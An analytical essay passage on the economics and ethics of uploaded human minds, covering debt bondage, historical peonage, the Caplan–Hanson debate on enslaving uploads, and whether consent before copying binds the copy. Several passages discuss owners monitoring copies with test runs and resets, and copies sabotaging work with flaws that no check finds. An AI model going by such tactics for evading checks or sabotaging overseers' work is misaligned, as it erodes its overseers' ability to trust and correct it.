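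*Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) shows how a state could compel work without guarding the worker. Bailey took a $15 advance on a year's farm labour at $12 a month, less $1.25 a month to repay the advance. He left after about five weeks without repaying. An Alabama statute let a jury treat this as proof that he had meant to defraud his employer, and a rule of evidence stopped him from testifying about his own intentions. He was sentenced to pay a $30 fine and costs, or serve 136 days of hard labour if he didn't pay. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the statute down because its natural effect was to make people work off their debts for fear of prison. The Court held that breaking the contract made Bailey liable for his employer's loss, "but not to enforced labor".

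A debt can also grow each time the worker tries to escape it. An Alabama court ordered Ed Rivers to pay $58.75 in fines and costs for petty theft. A farmer named Reynolds paid it, and in return Rivers agreed to work for him for almost ten months at $6 a month. Working off the sentence for the county would have taken 68 days at most. Rivers quit after a month. The court fined him one cent for breaking the contract and added $87.05 in costs, which a second farmer paid in return for more than fourteen months' work. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court called this an "ever-turning wheel of servitude" and held that it was peonage.

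Creditors can do much the same without a court. Urmila Bhoola, in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of slavery* (2016), describes creditors who change the interest rate, deduct penalties for poor work, or overcharge workers for food and tools. In the mines of eastern Congo, workers borrow to buy food and equipment when they start, then keep borrowing to live. Some debts pass from parents to children.

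An upload whose lender also owned its computer would be more vulnerable than any of these workers. The lender could raise the rent on the hardware, as creditors in Congo raise the price of food, but it could also switch the upload off. On paper, the upload might be free to quit at any time, and switching it off would only be the lender taking back a machine. The reasoning in *Bailey* suggests that a court should judge the arrangement by its effect rather than its written terms. If leaving a job means ceasing to run, the work is compulsory. But an upload could rely on that argument only if the law treated it as a person.

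### How long repayment takes

Let F be the debt, r the yearly interest rate, and s what the copy earns each year above its running cost. Suppose it hands over all of s. Interest adds r times the remaining debt each year, and the payments take off s, so the debt D changes at the rate

dD/dt = rD − s

Starting from D = F, the debt reaches zero after

T = −(1/r) ln(1 − rF/s)

years, as long as s is greater than rF, the interest on the original debt. If s is no more than that, the payments never reduce the debt and the formula has no answer.

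If the upload from the earlier examples, with running costs of 10 a year, owes 20 at 10 per cent interest, the first year's interest is 2. At a wage of 15, s is 5 and the upload is free in about 5 years. Cutting the wage by one-sixth, to 12.5, reduces s to 2.5 and roughly triples the term, to about 16 years. Cutting it by one-fifth, to 12, reduces s to 2, which covers only the interest, so the upload never repays the debt.

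These figures assume that the copy keeps nothing for itself. Under the wage condition, the least demanding lawyer would agree to a copy only if it had a surplus of 3 after paying its lender 2. That payment would cover only the interest on a debt of 20, so a copy that kept the surplus its original had insisted on would be in debt for life. To repay the debt in five years, it would have to give up the surplus.

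Galenson used the same kind of calculation in reverse. He assumed that delivering a servant cost £10 and that the interest rate was 10 per cent, then used the length of the contracts to work out how much servants must have earned. An unskilled man who signed at 20 brought his master about £2.70 a year above his keep, compared with first-year interest of £1. The copy on a wage of 15 is in a similar position, with a surplus two and a half times the interest. The servant was safer, though, because his term would end in four or five years even if his labour lost its value.

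A copy's labour would probably lose value, because the cheap copying that created it continues after it signs its contract. Suppose it works for two years at a wage of 15 and reduces its debt to about 13.4. If the wage then falls to 12, repaying the rest takes another 11 years. If the wage falls to 11 instead, the copy can pay only 1 a year against interest of 1.34, so the debt grows again. A contract to work "until the debt is paid", which everyone expected to last five years, then becomes permanent, although nobody has broken or rewritten it.

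Cheaper hardware doesn't necessarily help the copy repay its debt. In Hanson's growth model, if the price of computers halves every two years, so does the wage. If the copy's running cost falls at the same rate, its surplus falls from 5 to 2.5 after two years and to 1.25 after four, while its debt stays at 20, the price of the hardware when it was made. At 10 per cent interest, all the surpluses it will ever earn are worth about 11 when it is made, so it can never repay the debt. It has to compete with copies made later on cheaper hardware while still owing the original price of its own.

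### Would lenders avoid hopeless loans?

Hanson expects lenders to look for the copies most likely to repay. A lender who could foresee the fall in that last example would lend at most 11, and if the copy cost 20 to make, nobody would make it. Such foresight will prevent many bad loans, particularly in trades where everyone can see pay falling.

But a loan can be good for the lender even if the copy never gets free. A copy that pays 2 a year for ever on a debt of 20 gives its lender the full 10 per cent, and an investor who wanted a steady income might even prefer this to a loan that ended in five years. So careful lenders will turn down copies that can't pay the interest, but they have no particular reason to turn down copies that can never pay more than that.

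Lenders also cause some of the falls in pay that trap earlier borrowers. Each new lawyer slightly lowers the wages of all the existing ones, and a bank that finances the new lawyer bears none of the loss unless it also lent to the others. A single bank that lent to every lawyer would take this loss into account, but competing banks would not.

Hanson's enforcement methods further weaken the protection he describes. A lender is careful because it loses money if a copy defaults. If the copy's relatives have to cover the loss, the lender has less reason to be careful, and more copies will start life with debts that only their families can pay. Some lenders do not want repayment at all. Bhoola's report to the UN Human Rights Council describes bonded labourers who remain in debt even though their work is worth more than they borrowed, because a creditor who is also their employer profits from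 keeping them.

Hanson is less worried about debt in *The Future of Slavery*, a 2016 post on the economics of slavery. He describes a "debt package" in which a worker must pay off a loan but is mostly free to choose a job, a home and a way of living. He doesn't strongly object to such terms when people accept them voluntarily, as many do. He thinks most upload jobs would be too complex for close control to be profitable, so "Debt should be good enough" for employers. He may be right about loans that leave the worker free to change jobs, but he also notes that most slavery today is some form of debt bondage. Calling an arrangement a debt therefore doesn't tell us whether the worker has that freedom.

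Hanson also mentions claims on a percentage of income, which would adjust when wages fell. Whether this is gentler than a fixed debt depends on what the percentage applies to. Suppose the copy's running costs are 10. A claim on 20 per cent of wages takes 3 from a wage of 15 and leaves 12, which is enough. If the wage falls to 12, the claim takes 2.4 and leaves 9.6, and the copy can no longer pay for its own computer. A claim on 40 per cent of earnings above running costs takes 2 at the higher wage and 0.8 at the lower one, and it can never push the copy's income below its running costs.

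The lender will want something in return for taking this risk. Even at a steady wage of 15, it would need 80 per cent of the surplus for about seven years to recover 20 with interest. It would also worry that a copy that keeps only a fifth of its surplus has little reason to earn more, so it might ask for a say in the copy's hours and choice of job. The copy would then have given up some freedom to avoid some risk. This could be a good bargain if the claim ended on a fixed date, because if wages fell, the lender would lose money but the copy would not have to pay for longer.

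### What happens to a copy that can't pay?

In the colonies, failing to pay a debt could turn a free man into a servant. *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* quotes the terms of a 1640 loan of 2,000 pounds of cotton to Richard Atkinson, a Barbados planter. If he missed the repayment date, the lender could take him as a servant for six years. German emigrants to Pennsylvania often sailed before paying and had two weeks after landing to find the fare. Those who couldn't were indentured for long enough to cover it. In both cases the creditor could claim only a limited number of years' work.

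For an upload, the penalty could be the eviction that Hanson imagines, but a lender would not always choose it. If the wage is 11 and running costs are 10, the copy can pay 1 a year. That is less than the interest, but the lender may still do best to keep the copy working for as long as it can work. Eviction makes sense once the wage drops below 10, or when somebody else will pay more for the computer. The copies most at risk of permanent debt are therefore those that still earn a little more than they cost to run.

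*The Future of Slavery* suggests that poor uploads would do better to run more slowly and stay free, which Hanson thinks would keep some of them out of slavery. At a thousandth of full speed, almost any savings would cover an upload's running costs. This works well for an upload without debts, but one in debt would still owe interest of 2 a year and could earn almost nothing at that speed. At 10 per cent, its debt would double in about seven calendar years, which the upload would experience as two and a half days.

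Storage has the same problem. It costs very little, so a lender might store a defaulter until wages recover. But if the interest continues, a debt of 20 grows to about 54 in ten years. The copy then wakes up owing 5.4 a year in interest alone, more than it could pay even on its starting wage of 15. It would have a real chance of getting free only if somebody stopped the interest during storage and guaranteed that it would wake.

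A lender could also use the stored copy as collateral. A bank can't repossess a law student's education, but if it lent to an upload, it could keep the trained mind on file and start it on another computer for another employer. The collateral would be a person, and selling the file to recover the loan would come close to selling a slave.

The law could instead let the copy hand back its computer, cancel the rest of the debt, and require the lender to leave it enough to run slowly. At a thousandth of full speed, that would cost the lender only 0.01 a year, or 0.1 as a lump sum invested at 10 per cent. Cancelling the debt would cost far more, and lenders would charge higher interest to cover it. Some copies that could barely have afforded their debts would never be made, but the others could leave a bad job without being switched off.

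## Would it pay to enslave uploads outright?

A lender with a claim on a copy's wages still depends on the copy choosing to work. An owner could run the copy, keep everything it earned and punish it for slacking. In 2016 Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson debated how often this would be worth doing.

The exchange began with Caplan's review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib. Hanson assumes in the book that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans, yet he expects the copies to behave much as humans in general do. Caplan asked why nobody would pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life, and motivate them with threats of pain and death. Hanson had argued in the book that employers in advanced economies almost never use pain, which suggests it doesn't work well. Caplan answered that they avoid it because their workers would quit, and that the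 people in charge used pain freely where quitting meant death, as in Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany.

Hanson took Caplan to mean that all uploads would be slaves with no human personality, and complained in *The Future of Slavery* that Caplan gave no argument for this. In a second post, Caplan restated the claim as "a large majority", with "little human personality", and gave five reasons. He argued that most people would not see uploads as human, so the law wouldn't either. (The discussion of rights covers how much sympathy people would have.) Humans would decide whose brain to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, which could include slavery. They could select people with docile personalities. They could also make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them "life-or-death incentives to excel", and then demand the same performance from all the other copies under threat of horrible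 pain. Finally, he saw little reason for owners to soften later, because kindness would cost more as the upload economy grew, and workers chosen for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

### Four packages of control

Hanson set out his view in *The Future of Slavery* before Caplan listed these reasons. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights that can be divided in different ways. Under full control, an owner holds all of them and uses the threat of pain to force specific, unpleasant work, such as rowing a galley, digging silver or picking cotton. Under mixed control, the worker decides many details of the job, seldom suffers pain and keeps part of what it earns, perhaps enough to buy its freedom one day. Mixed control was more common for domestic slaves and for those who did complex work or had good chances to escape. Under a debt package, the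 worker is mostly free as long as it keeps up its payments. In a ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or its associates, often in return for a debt. An upload's copy family would be an obvious buyer.

Hanson thinks full control is inefficient for complex jobs. It is harder for an overseer to see whether a lawyer has thought of every way a contract might fail than to see whether a man is rowing, and a lawyer who hates the overseer may leave a flaw in the contract on purpose. Since most upload jobs would be complex, Hanson expects full control to be profitable only in some parts of the economy. He concedes that copies of a single enslaved upload could fill all the jobs in those parts, so a shortage of victims would not limit slavery.

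Caplan's review had already offered a counterexample, the nuclear scientists who built Stalin's bomb in fear of execution. Evidently people can do complex work under terror. But Stalin also gave the successful scientists money, cars and country houses, which is closer to mixed control.

Hanson also argues from history that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. His figure for the South is far too low. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, estimate that about 4 million people were enslaved on the eve of the Civil War, or 13 per cent of the whole country. Nearly all lived in the slave states, where they were about a third of the population. Slavery can evidently become very common in an economy whose main product suits it.

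Hanson reports that docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and that neurotic people are less productive. This is a weak argument, because an employer choosing from billions of people needs only one lawyer who is both docile and brilliant, and an average tendency doesn't rule her out. Hanson also found no data on how slave buyers valued docility, but he notes that they paid more for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which is close to the same thing. His point about personality is stronger. Docile, hard-working people are common today, and they have friends, tastes and opinions.

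### What test copies would reveal

Caplan thinks that if neither law nor conscience stops him, a selfish employer will refrain from enslaving his workers only because he doesn't know how much they can do. Suppose a lawyer drafts nine contracts in a week. She may be lazy, or the contracts may have been hard. An employer who can't tell which would punish honest workers along with idle ones, so he usually does better to reward results. The worker can then keep some of the gain from knowing more about the job than he does, which economists call an information rent. An owner of uploads could remove this rent by testing copies. If thirty copies of the lawyer, working under threat of death, average fourteen contracts a week, the owner knows that a copy drafting nine is holding back.

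Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, objected that this works only if tasks stay fairly uniform over long periods of subjective time. Ordinary workers would go three or four subjective years between checks if a human owner checked on them once a day, like sailors on the longest voyages a few centuries ago. The top managers might do millennia of work between inspections.

An owner could get round part of this. He could save the lawyer's state before each task, then sometimes run a second copy on the same task under a harsher threat. Rechecking one task in a hundred would raise his running costs by only about 1 per cent. The inspector could be an upload as fast as the workers, but the owner would then have to trust the inspector, and McCluskey expects upload managers to feel for their workers as human managers do.

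Rechecking doesn't help when nobody can measure the result. The flaws in a contract may not show until a lawsuit ten years later, and a programmer can leave a weakness in her code that no test finds. Threatening copies may even be riskier than threatening humans, because a million copies of one resentful programmer are likely to think of the same sabotage. The owner could watch test copies for sabotage, but he would catch only the kinds he knew how to recognise.

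An employer who owned no slaves could also use test copies. He could find out from paid volunteers how fast the lawyer can work, set a price per contract to match, and leave her almost no information rent. Caplan is right that copying removes something that protects human workers, but free uploads would lose it too, so the tests alone don't give an employer a reason to prefer a slave.

### When has coercion raised output?

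A preference for slaves would make sense if they produced more than free workers. Fogel and Engerman's *Time on the Cross* (1974) challenged historians' long-held view that they produced less. It concluded that slave plantations in the American South produced 40 per cent more than free northern farms from the same inputs, according to Econlib. San José State University's summary of the results puts free southern farms 9 per cent ahead of northern ones, which would leave the plantations about 28 per cent ahead of free farms in their own region. These comparisons depend partly on crop prices, and Hornbeck and Logan note that cotton prices rose rapidly in the 1850s.

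Fogel and Engerman also claimed that planters relied less on coercion than people had supposed. From the diary of Bennet Barrow, who enslaved many people, they calculated that those he enslaved were whipped an average of 0.7 times a year. Critics who rechecked the diary counted 1.1, according to Minding the Campus' *Slavery Revisited* (2024). Even the lower figure is consistent with constant fear, since on an estate of a hundred people it means a whipping about every five days.

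Later research accepts that coercion raised output but interprets this differently. According to Hornbeck and Logan, the highest estimates are that enslaved people produced 50 per cent more than they would have if free. Much of the difference came from gang labour, in which planters organised people into groups that worked intensely. After emancipation, landowners offered roughly two and a half times the ordinary pay for gang work, but few people took it. By 1880, farm output in the former slave states was 33 per cent below its 1860 level. Hornbeck and Logan follow earlier historians in attributing the fall to freed people choosing to work less, not to wartime destruction.

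They then compare the owners' gain with the enslaved people's loss, which was much larger on either of two estimates. A year's labour was worth about $60 per person to an owner, while free farm people in the South earned about $40. If people would have done gang work only for two and a half times those earnings, being forced to do it cost them at least $100 a year. The difference between $100 and $60, over 4 million people, is a net loss of about 4 per cent of the country's output in 1860. When Hornbeck and Logan instead value lost freedom by what people will pay to avoid a risk of death, the yearly cost rises to $420 per person and the net loss to 35 per cent of output. The higher estimate depends heavily on how one prices freedom.

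Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) show how this can happen in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*. In their model, an employer can spend money on "guns", meaning anything that makes refusing a job worse for a worker. Coercion of amount g reduces what the worker would get by refusing from u to u − g, so the employer can offer worse terms. He has to pay for success, and hard workers succeed more often, so coercion saves him most when he wants the most effort. Coercion therefore raises effort, but it reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker.

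Their model also suggests that coercion is less viable in jobs that require skills specific to one employer, because workers won't invest in skills that lead to harsher coercion. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea 1984) makes a related distinction between work that needs effort, where pain can be effective, and work that needs care, where rewards are more effective.

We can infer little about lawyers and programmers from the plantation figures, because gangs produced more by working bodies harder. The figures are more relevant to dull mental work whose output software can count. Resetting would make terror more practical for such work. A person who lives under threat for years may become exhausted, ill or vengeful, but an owner could restart an upload from the same saved copy every day. The drawback is that the upload would lose whatever it had learned that day.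 Hanson told a reader on Econlib that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Full control would therefore be most profitable for short tasks that need little memory of earlier ones.

Copying also weakens the protection that specific skills give to humans. An upload could learn a job as a free, well-paid professional, and someone could then enslave copies made after the training. An owner would also lose little by deleting a copy, because he would still have the computer and the file. A planter who killed an enslaved person destroyed a valuable asset, since the average price in 1860 was between $430 and $750 by Hornbeck and Logan's figures.

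### Who needs slaves when free workers are cheap?

Whether slavery pays also depends on what a free worker costs. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, began with Russia's peasants, who were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The state had given its soldiers land and expected them to live off what peasants produced on it. But land was plentiful, and a peasant who disliked the terms could move to newly conquered territory in the east, so landowners competing for workers had to offer them nearly everything they produced. The landowners could live off the peasants only once the government stopped the peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but not all three.

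When population grows until labour earns only subsistence, owning people becomes pointless, because a free worker costs little more than a slave and is probably more productive and less trouble. Hanson applies this to uploads in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on Overcoming Bias. If an upload costs $10 a year to create and earns $100, many people will be tempted to keep slaves on hidden computers, but the temptation mostly disappears if the upload earns little more than it costs.

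How much an owner would gain by enslaving uploads also depends on how well slaves work. The table shows the owner's yearly gain if an upload costs 10 a year to run and a free upload's output is worth exactly its wage. These gains are before the owner pays for guards, hiding places and legal risk.

| Free upload's wage | Coercion cuts output by 20% | Output stays the same | Coercion raises output by 50% |
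|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 140 |
| 15 | 2 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | −2 | 0 | 5 |

Slavery is very profitable at a wage of 100, even if slaves work badly, but at 10 it pays only if they outwork free uploads. A gain of 50 per cent would then be hard to get, since planters got theirs by forcing people to do work they would have refused if free, and an upload that can barely pay for its computer can't refuse much. Even the 5 that an owner gains at a wage of 15 might not cover his guards. A comment under *The Future of Slavery* gives an extreme case in which uploads earn 0.1 per cent more than they cost. Monitoring that adds 0.1 per cent to the cost would use up the whole profit, and even a slight preference among customers for free labour would put the slave owner out of business.

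Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if wages are very close to cost, but he forecasts that they could reach about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. If an upload costs 10 a year to run and the wage is 40, an owner whose slaves worked as well as free uploads would gain 30 a year from each.

Poverty can also make people easier to coerce. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers coerce workers more when those workers have worse alternatives, and an upload facing eviction from its computer has a very bad alternative. But a glut of labour lowers the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion less profitable. The net result depends on which effect is larger.

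The historical evidence is mixed but tends to support Domar. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, studied 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757 and found that landlords, on net, coerced more where there was more land per worker. But serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death, although the plague had made labour scarce. Domar admitted that he had no good economic explanation for this, and suggested that the landowners were too divided to get what they wanted from the government. High wages give owners a motive to coerce workers, but owners also need a state that will help them, or at least not stop them.

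### Free provided they stay poor

Domar writes that slaves in an overpopulated country become "free provided they stay poor". This could sound like no improvement, because an upload that earns 10 and spends 10 on its computer has no more money left than a slave whose owner pays the same bill.

Hornbeck and Logan's figures suggest that freedom still matters a great deal. They put an enslaved person's consumption at $30 a year and a free person's income at $40, so escape brought only $10 more to live on, while the estimated cost of enslavement was between $100 and $420. Most of the harm came from forced work, violence, separation from family and loss of control over one's life. A poor but free upload could refuse an employer who used pain, keep in touch with its relatives, and save a little towards a slow retirement, while an enslaved upload would need permission even to slow down.

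The upload can use these freedoms only if it can leave a job without losing its computer. Low profits give an outsider less reason to enslave it, but they don't improve its position with its employer. They also don't deter an owner who isn't seeking profit. Domar notes that slavery may persist in a poor society because owning people brings prestige, or because a slave is more reliable than a hired man.

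Caplan expects kindness to become more expensive as the upload economy grows. The total bill would rise, but the bill for each upload might not. If copying drives the wage down to 10, an owner could free his workers, hire them back at 10 each and lose almost nothing. Caplan's prediction is more plausible for a firm that owns the only trained copies of an exceptional worker. The firm could limit their number and charge far more for their work than they cost, so it would lose a large income every year by freeing them.

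Caplan has therefore shown that owners could control uploads more completely than any planter controlled a human being, but not that this control would usually be worth more than hired labour. Hanson's argument is stronger for ordinary jobs at subsistence pay, but it offers little reassurance about uploads whose work is easy to count or whose skills are scarce. It also does not cover the early years, when wages would still be far above the cost of running an upload and the law might not yet treat uploads as people.

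### Could a minimum wage increase slavery?

Many people would want to protect uploads from poverty with a minimum wage or a limit on copying. Hanson argues from the gap between $10 and $100 that either would reward anyone who kept slaves in secret, because it would keep pay well above cost. Detecting the slaves might require continual inspection of every object that could house a computer. Hanson calls letting wages fall to near subsistence a "far more robust solution".

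The incentive Hanson describes is real, and it applies to any policy or cartel that keeps wages high. But his solution makes every free upload poor to protect those who might otherwise be enslaved. Suppose a minimum wage of 100 a year leads to one hidden slave for every thousand free workers. Letting the wage fall to 10 would save one upload from slavery and cost each free worker 90 a year. Most people would probably reject this trade. If there were one slave for every free worker, his case would be much stronger. Nobody knows which ratio is more likely, because it depends on how easily an owner can avoid detection.

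Hiding a large business may be harder than he suggests. A single upload could run on a computer in a cupboard, but a million would need a great deal of power and cooling, and their owner would have to sell their work. Inspectors could trace electricity use and payments instead of searching every object. They could also make buyers prove who did the work, though small operations and foreign ones would still escape.

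A minimum wage makes slavery more tempting by raising the price of labour. A guaranteed income for free uploads would instead improve their alternatives to a bad job, which reduces coercion in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. Employers would find it harder to trap uploads living in the open, but the income would not stop anyone from running hidden slaves, who could never collect it. Owners or families might also make more copies just to claim the money. A government would then have to limit copying, which would push wages up and bring back some of the temptation to enslave.

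### Stolen copies

An owner might also acquire an upload by stealing one. Hanson told io9 that a thief could torture a stolen copy for its secrets, or enslave it to compete with its original. A believable threat to do either would also give the thief power over the original. Hanson expects most uploads to guard against mind theft for these reasons.

Stealing a copy of an upload differs from kidnapping because nobody goes missing, and the original may never learn that the copy exists. The thief can also start a million workers from one stolen file, without paying to train them, whereas a kidnapper gets one worker from each victim. If a stolen upload does work worth 15 a year and costs 10 a year to run, the thief gains 5 a year from each copy. A million copies would earn him 5 million a year, which could justify spending a lot on the break-in. Low wages reduce his profit on each copy, but he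 can spread the cost of the theft over as many copies as he can power and hide.

Thieves would be most attracted to uploads with rare skills. The family of the best lawyer in the world might keep her pay high by allowing only a few copies, and someone who stole her file could make more. Thieves might have little reason to steal uploads who do ordinary work. Hanson expects some uploads to offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready to do any task, and a thief who wanted cheap labour could use one of those.

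None of this protects a copy stolen for something other than labour. Torture for a password, for blackmail or for revenge might need only one copy and a few hours, and subsistence wages wouldn't make it worth any less to the thief. It would leave no scars, and the thief could delete the copy afterwards, or restore it to a state saved before the torture so that it remembered nothing. Investigators might find logs or traces of the computing used, but only if the thief had kept the records or someone else controlled the machine.

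Preventing theft therefore matters more for uploads than catching thieves afterwards. Families could encrypt stored minds, and manufacturers could build computers that run a mind only with its permission. These protections would have to work for as long as any copy of the file survived, because a thief could keep an encrypted mind until he learned how to decrypt it.

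## Can consent given before copying bind the copy?

Unlike a stolen copy, most copies in Hanson's scenario would remember agreeing. Suppose a firm offers a contract lawyer a fee to let it copy her. The copy will work for the firm for ten years to repay what it cost to make. She thinks the terms are fair and signs, and the firm copies her that evening. She goes home to her husband and her job, while the copy, which also remembers signing, has ten years of work ahead of it. The contract would need to specify whether these are calendar years or years as the copy experiences them, because at Hanson's speed factor of 260, ten calendar years would last the copy 2,600. If the copy says on its first morning that it doesn't want to do the work, can the firm hold it to the contract?

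The firm has a reasonable case for holding the copy to the promise made before copying. The copy can't claim it misunderstood the terms, because it remembers understanding them, and it still has all the reasons that made them seem fair. People change far more in ten years than the copy has changed overnight, yet a woman of 45 still owes the mortgage she took out at 35. The firm also paid for the copy only because of the promise. If such promises never bound anybody, firms would pay for fewer copies, and this one may be glad it exists.

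A lawyer who agrees that her copy will work for a firm for ten years has less reason to read the contract carefully than a woman taking out a mortgage, because she keeps her husband and her job, collects the fee, and does none of the work. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss consent using an invented brain emulation called Emma. They point out that we demand much better evidence of informed consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment. Ten years' labour is more like giving a kidney, and it isn't clear that the lawyer who signs is the one who gives up those years.

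### Is the copy the woman who signed?

If the copy is the signer, it made the promise and should keep it. But the woman who went home has at least as good a claim to be the signer, so the promise binds her too. The firm also can't treat the copy as the signer only when work is due. It would have to accept that the copy is married, owns the house and has earned the fee. And if both are the same person as the signer, they are the same person as each other, which is hard to believe after one has spent a week on holiday and the other has spent it drafting contracts.

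The copy could instead be a branch of the signer. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis argued that when one person divides into two, two people existed all along and shared a body until they parted. If so, both the copy and the woman who went home signed the contract, agreeing that one of them would do all the work and the other would get all the benefit. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought that links of memory, intention and character between earlier and later selves matter more than strict identity. He also thought it defensible to hold that a promise loses some of its force as those links weaken. By that reasoning, the contract binds the copy most strongly on the first morning, less with each later year, and very little after a century.

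If both branches signed, fair terms would be those the lawyer would accept without knowing which branch she would be. Suppose she is herself an upload, so that either mind could go home, and the firm tosses a coin after copying to decide which one does. In the earlier invented example, the original's life scored 60 and the copy's 10. If the fee adds 2 to the original's score, the lawyer goes from 60 to 62 under the contract as written, and she signs. With the coin toss, she has equal chances of 62 and 10, an average of 36, and will probably refuse. She would accept the toss only if the copy's life scored at least 58. This test may be too strict, because a woman who expects to live on in both branches could add the two scores, get 72 and sign. Either way, she would be counting the copy's ten years as partly her own, which she has no reason to do under the contract as written.

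Finally, the copy could be a new person. Bradley and Saad take this view of Emma's copies, and they count deleting one as destroying a person. If so, the lawyer's signature carries no more weight than a parent's would. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, cites the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Kavka and Bales both judge this wrong even if the child is better off as a slave than never existing. The lawyer knows her copy's mind far better than any parent knows a child's, so her signature is good evidence of what the copy would have agreed to, but it is not the copy's own agreement.

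How people think about identity also affects who will sign. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes the argument that in any sizeable population some people will consent to copying with almost no assurances about what happens to the copy. The obvious candidates are egoists who don't identify with their copies, and a firm that wants to promise little will recruit them first. But an egoist's copy will share her outlook, so it will regard her as somebody else and have no more reason to keep her promise than she had to care about its life. Consent carries more weight when it comes from someone who thinks of the copy as herself, but she will hold out for better terms.

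Another contributor suggests treating all the copies of one person as a single legal unit, with one vote and shared blame for crimes. The unit could govern itself as it liked, even as a dictatorship. One might call this fair because every copy, before the split, chose the arrangement that put some copies in charge of others, and a copy at the bottom would have done the same to the rest. That may show bad character, but we don't usually enslave people for bargains they would have been willing to impose on others. A third contributor objects that copying comes in degrees, from an exact duplicate to something more like a child, so the law would have to decide how far a copy can diverge before the unit loses authority over it.

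### May anyone sell herself?

Even if the copy is the signer in every sense that matters, she may not have been able to sign her freedom away. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should not be binding. We let people make their own choices because we value their freedom, and someone who sells herself into slavery gives up all later use of that freedom. The principle of freedom, he wrote, cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". He also doubted that any contract, except perhaps one about money, should leave no way to back out. In his earlier *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but not when they make an irrevocable decision about what will suit them years later, with no experience of it. Someone who signs an irrevocable contract before she has ever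 been a copy is making that kind of decision.

Uploads could make up for some of this inexperience. Before signing, the lawyer could talk to an earlier copy of herself that has served the full ten years and whose tastes would be closer to hers than any other witness's. If that copy ran at 260 times human speed, she would wait only two weeks to hear from it. But the first copy would have no such help, and the firm might introduce her only to copies that had enjoyed the work.

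Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery, but that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody may choose for another. On this view, the lawyer's consent binds the copy only if the copy is the same person as the lawyer, and Nozick's own theory of identity counts against that. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he argued that a person survives as whoever continues her most closely. The lawyer who went home and the copy both have her memories, but only the lawyer still has her original brain. On Nozick's account, she is therefore the closer continuer, and the copy is somebody else, whom her consent cannot bind.

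Others hold that some rights can't be given away, even willingly. The economist David Ellerman argues that a worker cannot hand over her will. An employer who hires a van can drive it himself, but a worker has to decide to do as he says. If he tells her to help with a robbery and she does, a court will convict them both. She therefore can't fulfil a contract that treats her as his tool. Ellerman rejects ordinary wage labour on the same grounds. The legal scholar Randy Barnett draws a milder conclusion from a similar argument. He holds that a court may order a worker who quits to pay damages, but not to return to work.

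By deleting a copy's reluctance, a firm that could edit uploaded minds might get closer to owning the copy's will than Ellerman thought possible. But that wouldn't make the contract binding, because the more the firm edits, the less remains of the person who was supposed to keep the promise.

| | Ten-year term | Unlimited term | Right to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Acceptable with some way out | Void | Yes, though the copy may owe money |
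| Nozick | Binds the copy only if it is the signer | The same | Only if the contract includes one |
| Barnett | Valid, but only money can enforce it | The same | Always |
| Ellerman | Void if it makes the copy a tool | Void | Always |

### What a right to withdraw would need

Most of these arguments give the copy some right to leave. That right is worth little unless it covers the file from which the firm started the copy as well as the computer the copy runs on. Bradley and Saad imagine a firm that keeps returning Emma to the states in which she works best. For much office work, that means believing she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. A firm could use the same method to keep copies willing to work. It could save the lawyer an hour after she signed and start again from that file whenever a copy had second thoughts, so that each new copy would remember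 signing but have no memory of quitting.

The firm could also make a thousand workers from the file, although the lawyer agreed to only one copy. Each would sincerely remember agreeing. A copy's memory of consent is therefore poor evidence that anybody consented to that copy, and the firm should have to show a record of what the signer allowed. The "open source" uploads that Hanson expects would be consenting in advance to tasks that nobody had yet thought of, so it is hard to call their consent informed.

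Asking the copy again after it wakes would be better, provided that it can safely refuse. Somebody would then have to pay for the copies that refuse. One solution is for the contract to bind the woman who signed it. She would promise that her copy will want the work, and compensate the firm if it doesn't. If a copy costs 20 to make and one in ten refuses, insurance would cost her about 2 per copy. Hanson suggests insurance for a similar problem, where the law fines a whole copy family for one member's crime. Insurance would also give the signer a reason to read the contract carefully, since copies would refuse harsh terms more often and insurers would charge more to cover them.

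### Could a firm make the copy want to stay?

If the firm altered the copy to enjoy its work, it would have fewer refusals to insure against. Steve Petersen defends something close to this in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), arguing that we may build robots with minds like ours that want, by design, to do jobs we dislike. One of his examples is a robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as people find an orgasm. He thinks slavery requires forcing people to work against their will, and nobody has to force this robot to do the washing. In his view, if the robot reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, making it stay would be slavery.

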